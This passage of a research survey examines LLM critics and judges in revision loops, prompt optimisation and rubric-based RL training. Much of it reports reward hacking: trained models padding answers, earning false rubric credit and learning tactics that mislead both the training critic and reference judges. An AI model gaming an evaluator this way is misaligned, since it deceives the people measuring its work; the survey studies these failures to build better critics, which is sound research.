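Javaji and colleagues also studied repeated revision without a critic. Four models worked on 50 problems in each of three areas: scientific ideas, programming and very hard maths. The models revised each first answer eleven times. Each time, the model received only its previous answer and a short instruction such as "improve it".

In programming, the first few answers determined the outcome. When told to make the code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of problems at the first attempt and on almost none by the fourth. When the instructions were vaguer, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The set-up probably exaggerates the decline. A normal loop keeps showing the model the task, but here the model no longer saw it after its first answer and could easily lose a requirement.

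Maths accuracy improved late in the sequence of twelve answers, rising from 32% to 45% for Claude and from 7% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Llama ended at 82% when asked to explain each step in more detail, but at 34% to 44% when asked to "improve" its solution or make it "better". It would be surprising if such a small model really solved 82% of problems at this level. The Gemini model that checked the answers against the reference solutions read all twelve together and may have been too generous to long explanations.

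In *RealCritic*'s multi-round tests, where the models wrote critiques, three models steadily lost accuracy relative to their starting point, one held its gains, and GPT-4o had mixed results. Only o1-mini kept a large improvement throughout, most of it from the early rounds. Extra rounds therefore seem to help models that can already find their own mistakes.

One safeguard is to accept a revision only if a judge prefers it to the previous version. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared loops with and without this check. Without it, the answers became longer and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. With it, later answers won more often, and the loop ended when the judge found no further improvement. But in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the models' translations passed a similar check for ten rounds without getting better, so whether the safeguard works depends on which judge is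 used.

Even the first round of revision can change too much if the original answer is good. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, studied this at Microsoft using written answers to questions about companies. Finance professionals picked the best of three answers to each question and commented on it. A language model then produced two separate revisions of the winning answer. For one, it used the written comments. For the other, it saw only which answer had won and had to infer what made that answer better and what could still be improved.

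Another 100 professionals rated the original and both revisions for 50 questions, without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two methods was not. The written comments added less than the researchers had expected. In one case, the vote-based revision did better because it cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478.

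How much the ratings changed depended strongly on the original's rating, which the averages don't show. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, those rated 7 to 8 hardly changed, and those rated 9 to 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Part of this is probably chance, because an original that happened to receive unusually high ratings would then appear to get worse. But the original had the highest average of the three versions on 18 of the 50 questions, so revision was often unnecessary. The critics were people and the loop ran for one round, so the study is more a test of revision than of a model's scores.

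### What a stronger critic adds

The essay experiment could not separate the critic's ability from the author's. Three other studies come closer, all on tasks with checkable answers.

In one part of *RealCritic*, models corrected other models' solutions, half of which were wrong. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 55% and 66%, with o1-mini again the best. This gain may not come from the critique, because the critic also wrote the corrected solution and could raise accuracy just by being good at maths. Four of the six models were at least as accurate when they solved the same problems from scratch, so reading another model's solution did not help them and sometimes lowered their accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, got 59% right by itself and 55% when correcting other models' solutions.

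Kim tested whether larger models could pick the best version from the table loop. For each of 75 financial tables, GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model scored the stored versions. Choosing the version with the highest score gave a result 0.010 below the first version with GPT-5.4 and 0.005 below it with Claude. Neither model was reliably better than choosing at random, although a perfect choice would have gained about 0.02. The sample is small, and the larger models might have been more useful if they had also written the comments rather than only scoring finished tables.

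The best evidence for a stronger critic comes from a loop that revises prompts. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had a critic compare the answers that two prompts produced for the same question. The loop used its comparisons on the most promising prompts and wrote variants of the one that beat the most other prompts. In the standard version, Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and judged the answers. The final test measured accuracy against the known answers.

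On a task about geometric shapes, the Llama critic did little better than chance. When two prompts led to different answers, it chose the right answer 59% of the time, and the winning prompts reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for a rival optimiser. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the right answer 87% of the time, and with Claude as the critic the loop outperformed the rival at every budget tested. On two other tasks, Llama's choices were already 85% and 89% correct, so a better critic had less room to improve the results.

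In that case the stronger critic could solve problems that the weaker one could not. Kim's larger judges instead had to rank versions that were often nearly identical. A developer can find out which situation applies by testing the candidate critic on pairs of outputs from the loop, with known answers, before paying to run it every round.

### Prompts tuned to one judge and scored by another

If a loop has fitted a prompt only to its critic's quirks, the prompt should score worse with a different judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Swiss law exam questions with two judges as critics, a lenient one (Qwen3-32B) and a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). In each of six rounds, the loop identified answers that scored worse than they had with the original prompt, and the model whose prompt was being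 revised edited it to fix them. The edited prompt then had to score well on 240 other questions. Both judges scored the final prompts from 0 to 100 on 2,541 new questions.

| Revised model | Judge | Original prompt | Tuned to strict critic | Tuned to lenient critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Strict | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Lenient | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Strict | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
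| Qwen3-32B | Lenient | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Lenient | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Strict | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lenient | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

Every prompt also raised the score from the judge it was not tuned to. Prompts tuned to the lenient critic gained an average of 6.7 points with the strict judge, while those tuned to the strict critic gained 3.1 with the lenient one. For three of the four models, even the strict judge gave a higher score to the prompt tuned to the lenient critic than to the one tuned to the strict critic.

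Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each critic gave. The strict critic mostly objected to content that did not belong in the answer, which led to prompts full of narrow prohibitions. One prohibition listed articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation case, which is of little use for other questions. The lenient critic mostly pointed out omissions, and its prompts set out general steps for analysing a legal problem.

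The study is too small to show that developers should always choose a lenient critic. It had only two critics, which differ in size and developer as well as in strictness, and one optimisation run for each combination. It does show that the larger model isn't always the better one to tune against, since DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Qwen3-32B. Tuning one model's prompt to several judges at once and counting only the lowest score didn't help much either. The resulting prompt gained 1.0 point with the lenient judge and lost 0.8 with the strict one.

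The transferred gains also do not prove that the legal answers were better. The researchers read answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all were longer than the originals. If both judges overrate answers that look thorough, a prompt that encourages length will score well with both. Lawyers would need to grade a random sample of answers to settle this.

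Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on prompts for answering web search questions. They took ten prompts from their own loop and ten from the rival optimiser, and had judges from other model families score the same stored answers against reference answers. With the original Llama judge, their prompts scored 0.18 points higher than the rival's on a 1 to 5 scale. The lead was 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

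The lead therefore did not depend on biases particular to Llama's scoring. But the comparison was with prompts optimised by another method that also uses a model as its critic, so a bias that both methods exploited equally would cancel out. Ten volunteers also compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods differently. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher.

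Both studies found that gains survive a change of judge, and the legal study also found that the size of the surviving gain depends on the critic used for tuning. But the judges were all language models, so any gains that came from errors they share would survive along with the real improvements.

### When to stop

In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) compared stopping rules on identical drafts. For six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers to 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, and a second copy criticised them. Shrivastava then worked out where each rule would have stopped. The same 8B model scored answer quality from 0 to 1, with access to the passages and the correct answer. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds. Tokens are the units of text that determine the cost.

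| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning barely changes twice in a row | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Combine the last two rules with a quality score each round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
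| Pick the best-scoring round afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Keeping the first draft scored highest among the rules a developer could use in practice, though its lead over six rounds of revision could be due to chance. A small program on the developer's own computer can cheaply measure whether the meaning has changed. Scoring every draft cost more than it saved. The answer to one yes-or-no question grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds, while its quality score rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

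The last row is weak evidence that a much better draft usually exists somewhere in the sequence, because the same scores both picked the best draft and measured its quality. The highest of six random scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the whole 0.115. Kim's table experiment gives better evidence that good drafts get lost, because a program measured their quality against the correct tables.

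A critic's approval is a poor signal, whether given or withheld. Shrivastava's critic almost never approved a draft, so the loop always ran to the end. GPT-4 gave a perfect score to a translation that still had the wrong animals. Accepting a revision only when its score is clearly higher is safer but may block every revision. Kim simulated a rule that replaced the first table only if a later one beat its score by a set margin. No margin improved the results on both datasets, and on the financial tables the margins that prevented harm rejected every revision.

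These results support limiting revision to perhaps two or three rounds for most texts and keeping the first version as a candidate for the final choice. A loop that writes code should return the last version that passed its tests. Longer runs make sense where an outside check can confirm progress, as in maths with known answers. Ling and colleagues recommend revising only answers whose estimated quality falls below a usable level. That requires a trustworthy estimate, which the essay experiment suggests should come from a grader that has not seen the earlier drafts or comments.

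Liu and colleagues propose a rule that lets a revision loop start over. After each revision, the loop compares the new answer with the old one. If they differ, a model picks the better one. If they agree and look correct, the loop stops, and if they agree but look wrong, the model writes a new answer from scratch. They report an average improvement of 10.1% over other methods on maths and common-sense questions. The rule works best for answers that are easy to compare, such as a number or a yes or no. Two versions of an essay will almost always differ, so the loop would depend on the model's choice every time.

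## Experiments that train a model against a critic

Studies from 2025 that trained models against a rubric critic mostly reported how much the models improved. Several from 2026 measured how much of that improvement remained when a different judge did the grading.

### Gains from rubric training, and who graded them

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about as many science prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model with a critic that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher than that model on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

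GPT-4o-mini was the critic during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so any undeserved credit the model had learnt to get from it would have counted as a gain in the final test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because that benchmark has an answer key, but its multiple-choice questions don't test the open-ended writing that rubrics are meant for.

A smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts helps explain the gain. The model scored 23.9% after training with plain ratings, 31.7% when the critic could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 32.0% when the critic had a rubric written without a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with rubrics that drew on reference answers and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference answer alone, but a lead of 0.3 points is too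 small to support that. The reference answer and the weakest rubric each gave the critic something specific to check, and each was enough to produce most of the improvement.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used a larger critic. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions and scored two answers to each instruction. It gave every checklist item 25 scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged to reduce noise. For items that a program could check exactly, such as a required keyword, they averaged the program's result with the critic's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable and the worse one less.

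Because DPO trains on stored answers, the model cannot find new ways to exploit the critic during training. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to be direct and contain no off-topic material.

The final model improved on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same 72B critic but no checklist lowered the share to 70.3%, so the gain came from the checklist, not the critic's size. Combining the critic and the programs also worked better than using the critic alone (73.8%) or the programs alone (73.6%). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a similar result for training that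 combined rubric scores with exact checks.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained the model against Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. Skywork beat the checklist critic on that test, by 89.9 to 80.7 on hard chat questions and by 98.1 to 88.5 on reasoning. But training against Skywork lowered the FollowBench result to 69.5%. The paper's title still slightly overstates the case, because Skywork brought a much larger gain than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests.

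### A gain that experts confirmed

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models at Meta to write research plans. Other models extracted research goals from published papers and wrote ten criteria for each. The critic was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it was no stronger than the model it graded, but it was also given the criteria and a reference solution, which the model in training could not read. The critic credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines against faults such as vagueness and needless cost. Plans grew longer and longer in early runs, so the researchers penalised any plan of more than 750 words.

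Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model's plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity.

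Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the reference judge during training, had partly revealed this problem. From about step 120 they diverged from the critic's scores, which kept rising, so the researchers used the model from step 100. Stopping there avoided the divergence in overall scores, but not in every component. The critic's scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose while Claude's fell. The experts' verdict on feasibility agrees with Claude's, and they were grading plans from step 100, before the overall scores diverged.

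The table shows who graded the main gains. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Study | Gain | Critic in training | Who graded the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Up to 31% on HealthBench | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond | GPT-4o-mini | Answer key |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 77.3 to 78.6 on IFEval | Qwen2.5-72B and programs | Programs |
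| Viswanathan and colleagues | 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-72B and programs | A language model |
| Goel and colleagues | Preferred in 70% of comparisons | Copy of the starting model | 25 experts |
| Goel and colleagues | 12% to 22% on plans in several fields | Copy of the starting model | Three frontier models |

The gains are in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable. But there was some improvement whether answer keys, programs or experts were used to judge the results, so rubric training can clearly make a model better. The last row is less certain than the human result above it because, when the three frontier models graded the plans from the expert study, their majority verdicts had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

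### The same training with a weak and a strong critic

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the critic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the critic and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and did the same with 19,806 science prompts. Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 test prompts. The training critic and the panel of three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores had to come from the graders' verdicts rather than the rubrics.

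With the weak critic, the critic's score rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong critic, the two scores stayed close throughout.

To find out how much of the apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which are those the critic marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They defined

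exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the critic starts crediting criteria with a total weight of 50, and all three judges reject criteria worth 20 of that, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as false only if all three judges reject it, which keeps the estimate cautious.

| Field and critic | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
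|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

These rates are far higher than the critics' error rates before training. GPT-4o-mini had given false credit on about 10% of medical criteria, yet at least 39% of its new credits were false from the first measurement. Selection explains part of this gap. A criterion can gain credit because the answer improved or because the critic made a mistake, so mistakes make up a larger share of new credits than of all verdicts.

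Selection can also raise the exploitation rate without any increase in the number of mistakes. Suppose every 25 steps bring 40 false credits of equal weight, while genuine new credits fall from 60 to 20 because the model has less left to learn. The exploitation rate then rises from 40% to 67%. The rate alone therefore doesn't prove that the model got better at exploiting GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing after the panel's had stopped, which is stronger evidence that it did.

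Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14B and 32B models, again using the weak critic. Both models earned higher scores from the panel than the 7B model did, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

As a check with different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1 graded the medical models' answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The starting score was about 0.23. With the weak critic, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of the gain from training. With the strong critic, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316, a final gain nearly twice the weak critic's.

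Training with the weak critic therefore still improved the model on this measure. But HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong critic. Each combination of field and critic had only one training run, so scores might peak at different steps in a second run.

### Three kinds of false credit

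The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the critic and the panel, then wrote a sentence on why the critic was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. The table adds an invented example for each category, using the question about a minor burn.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
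|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Explains when to see a doctor and why | When to see a doctor, but no reason |
| The critic treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that butter should not go on a burn | Only the advice to use cool water |
| The critic accepts related content as a match | 29.4% | Advises against bursting blisters | A remark that burns can blister |

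The most common problem, at 32.9% of all cases, was that the critic marked a two-part criterion as met when the answer met only one part. It did this despite grading instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part. Splitting such criteria into separate items would probably prevent some of these errors.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both critics, in both fields and at every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. If so, a stronger critic makes the same mistakes less often, but a model in training can still learn to cause them.

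The categories are less certain. GPT-5.4 had been one of the three judges whose verdicts defined a false credit. Its instructions also required it to begin each sentence by saying that the critic had failed, so it could not report that the panel had been too strict, for example when a doctor would consider an unstated point obvious.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Because grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the revised model's own probabilities. They call this signal the self-internalisation gap.

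They gave the model the rubric in its instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the model found the text of those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes answers that follow it easier to predict. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap close to zero means the model writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

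In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak critic, the gap stopped closing or widened again in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The critic's own score did not reveal this change, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. The same was true of the reward in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases.

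By the panel's measure, though, the choice of when to stop made little difference. Across the three sizes of medical model, the checkpoint with the best critic score was between 0.45% and 1.81% below the panel's peak score, while the checkpoint chosen using the gap was at most 0.13% below it. On HealthBench, running too long led to a larger loss, about 5% of the peak.

In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when its instructions included the rubric, higher than any model scored without the rubric at any point in training. The model could already do much of what the criteria required, so training seems to have taught it mainly to guess what a rubric would contain. The gap between scores with and without the rubric is also a limited signal, because it measures how well the model has absorbed its rubrics. If a rubric omits something important, the gap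 can close while the answers get worse.

### Critics that reason before scoring

GPT-OSS-120B differs from GPT-4o-mini in many ways besides reasoning at length before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning. Like Gao and colleagues (2022), they defined quality by one model's scores. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 critics to reproduce those scores.

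Critics without reasoning learned to output the score directly. Critics with reasoning first learned to imitate the text in which GPT-OSS-120B had worked out its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for coming close to its score:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² ÷ 81

Being off by 3 points, for example, gives a reward of 1 − 9/81 = 0.89. Liu and colleagues used the finished critics to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on 1,000 new prompts.

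The table shows each critic's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha times 100) and what happened to the reference score when models trained against that critic. Effort levels refer to how long GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in the examples that the critic learned from.

| Critic | Agreement | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
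| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, no examples to imitate | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted how a critic would perform in training. The 14B critic without reasoning had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning critic, but models trained against the 14B critic learned to exploit it. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised the 14B critic's agreement to the highest in the table but did not prevent the hacking. Three of the 8B and 4B critics had agreement within 0.1 of each other but produced clearly different training results. As in Mahmoud and colleagues'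 test of candidate critics, agreement was measured on answers written before this training began.

Among critics without reasoning, larger ones delayed the hacking and allowed quality to peak higher, but models learned to hack critics of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, did not prevent the hacking. Models trained against a very small critic (1.7B) with reasoning also eventually lost quality, though less severely than those trained against a critic of the same size without reasoning.

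Models trained with critics that imitate a strong model's reasoning at length improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their reference scores rose sharply. The rise does not show that such critics solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B as well as their critic, and that the same tactics also misled the judge in Arena-Hard.

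The high reference scores therefore don't show that reasoning critics produced better models. One explanation is that the critics learned GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning. The reference score falls when a trick fools only the critic, but a trick that also fools GPT-OSS-120B looks like real improvement. Critics trained without examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning to imitate did not lead to models that scored highly with it, which fits this explanation. The slow improvement early in training may have been genuine, but we can't tell from the reference scores.

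### What a stronger critic buys

A stronger critic reduces false credit and postpones hacking. The best evidence is a comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the stronger critic cut false credits to about a seventh and nearly doubled the final gain on HealthBench. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that, within one model family, weaker critics led to faster hacking. It cites an experiment on creative writing with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in which the critic's size mattered most, even when the critic was much larger than the model it graded.

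Some experiments found only small benefits from a stronger critic. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with four critics. With rubrics, the model scored 26.7% when trained with a 7B critic, 25.0% with 14B, 26.2% with 32B and 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Without rubrics, it scored 22.0% with the 7B critic and 24.9% to 25.4% with the others, so a detailed rubric may make up for some of a small critic's weakness. However, these runs lasted 300 steps, which may be too short to show the full harm of a weak critic. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the HealthBench score of the model trained with a weak critic only started to fall after step 200.

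When Goel and colleagues trained a 4B model with a 30B critic instead of a 4B one, the share of criteria that Claude Sonnet 4 considered met rose from 21.7% to 23.3%. The run with the larger critic was also twice as long, so even this small gain may not be due to the critic. Removing the KL penalty raised the share by a further 6.4 points. The penalty slows real learning, so a model that has not yet reached its peak benefits from moving further from its starting point, even though the theory of over-optimisation treats that distance as a source of risk.

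The main drawback of a better critic is the computing time it needs. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run a reasoning critic as to train the model, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight processors to score each item in their data 25 times. Cutting this to five scores per item saved more than half the time and lowered accuracy only slightly on two benchmarks, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

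### When another model checks the critic

In most of these experiments, the evidence of improvement came from another language model. A separate judge is much better than none. Claude detected the growing complexity of Goel and colleagues' plans, and the three-model panel exposed credit that GPT-4o-mini had given wrongly. A drop in a reference judge's score is a useful warning, but a rise can come from a weakness the judge shares with the critic, without any real improvement.

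The risk of shared weaknesses is greater when the training critic and the model that grades the results are closely related. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, used GPT-OSS-20B as one of its two training critics and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, to grade the trained models. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by combining judges from three developers and counting a credit as false only if all three rejected it, but this rule misses any false credit that even one judge accepts. They also did not check the panel against human experts on answers from the trained models, where shared weaknesses would matter most. The panel's close match with the strong critic is encouraging, but it does not rule out shared weaknesses.

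Reading a sample of answers from late in training is an easy safeguard, and it revealed the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment. An exact check is better, if the task allows one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built such a task from access rules for software. A program decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter model must then explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score. The score falls if the model leaves out a relevant feature or adds an irrelevant one.

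The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, and with several flawed versions of the check. The true score started at 0.731.

| What the reward checked | Final reward score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (average of two runs) | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features suffice for the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the relevant features are all present | 0.974 | 0.692 |
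| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations under the two checks that did not penalise irrelevant features. In one explanation from late in training, it named eight features when three had determined the decision. Nearly every answer passed the check on the decision alone, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the check for sufficient features always led to a lower true score than the exact check, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the difference varied too much to predict.

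The language model judge did no harm in this experiment, but it only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program calculated the score. A rubric critic has to decide whether the content is adequate, which leaves much more room for error.

Arunkumar and colleagues could also identify the dangerous checks before training, by writing pairs of explanations of known quality and counting how often each check preferred the worse one. The check for sufficient features did so in 21% of pairs, and the check on the decision alone in 50%, no better than chance. Developers without an exact score can build a similar test by deliberately spoiling good answers. Gunjal and colleagues did this with 3,027 physician-approved answers, using OpenAI's o3 to add errors, remove important information or make the advice vaguer. A test for a critic in training should also include padded answers,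 which theirs did not, because the checks that led to the lowest true scores in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment detected omissions well but did not penalise superfluous material.

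## Studies of what rubrics leave out

A critic can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer full marks if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with the answer. A better critic can't fix this problem, though it can fix false credit.

Researchers can separate the two problems by having the same judges compare answers both with and without the rubric. If the verdicts differ, the rubric is the likely cause.

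### The same judges with and without a rubric

In a second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical model they had trained with the strong critic. Their panel of three frontier models compared its answers to 500 prompts with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. Adding the rubric switched the verdict to the trained model on 304 of these and to the original on only 8.

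The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. They evaluated every pair in both orders to cancel out order bias.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
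| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training had made the answers more complete and worse in every other respect.

The choice of critic still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak critic and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak critic and 0.31 with the strong one. (The table gives 1.02 rather than 0.95, probably because these ratings come from only one of the three judges, GPT-5.4.) But even the best of the four models, trained on science with the strong critic, won 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the original model.

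### Things to include and things to avoid

A presence criterion is met when an answer contains something, such as a fact, a warning or a table, and an absence criterion is met when the answer avoids something, such as an unsupported claim. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) classifies criteria by their wording alone. "Correctly states that X" is a presence criterion, despite the word "correctly", because it requires a particular fact.

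Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Almost half the weight went to criteria that require one specific statement. Only 3.6% went to criteria that require the critic to check whether the answer's claims are true.

They suggest that this imbalance arises because desired content is easier to list than possible errors. A doctor can write down the five facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be false, misleading or bloated. A model trained on such a rubric can raise its score by adding material, and loses few points if some of it is wrong.

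The scores changed as this explanation predicts. The trained model met 42.5% of presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Given the weights, the gain on presence criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the rubric score, and the loss on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. The largest rise was in criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The model met 60.4% of these, up from 25.6%. A stock sentence can satisfy many of them, and the rubric-free safety rating did not improve.

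### A false answer with full marks

The rubric for treating a minor burn has a similar gap. Its 14 points cover cool running water, when to see a doctor, a clean dressing and not using butter. Suppose an answer includes all of this, but also advises holding ice against the skin, which can injure it further, and adds three paragraphs on the history of burn treatment. It scores 14/14, or 1. A short, accurate answer that leaves out only the dressing scores 12/14, or 0.86.

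The butter criterion covers only one mistake. A developer could replace it with "Recommends anything that could make the burn worse", keeping the weight of −4. The answer with the ice then scores 10/14, or 0.71, while the short answer still scores 0.86, so the better answer now scores higher. Penalising the padding requires a separate criterion, such as "Includes material that does not help the reader treat the burn".

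Both new criteria are harder to apply than the ones about water and dressings because they require knowing that ice is harmful and deciding which material is useful. Broader criteria therefore bring back some of the judgement that a rubric was meant to remove.

### Does the imbalance cause the decline?

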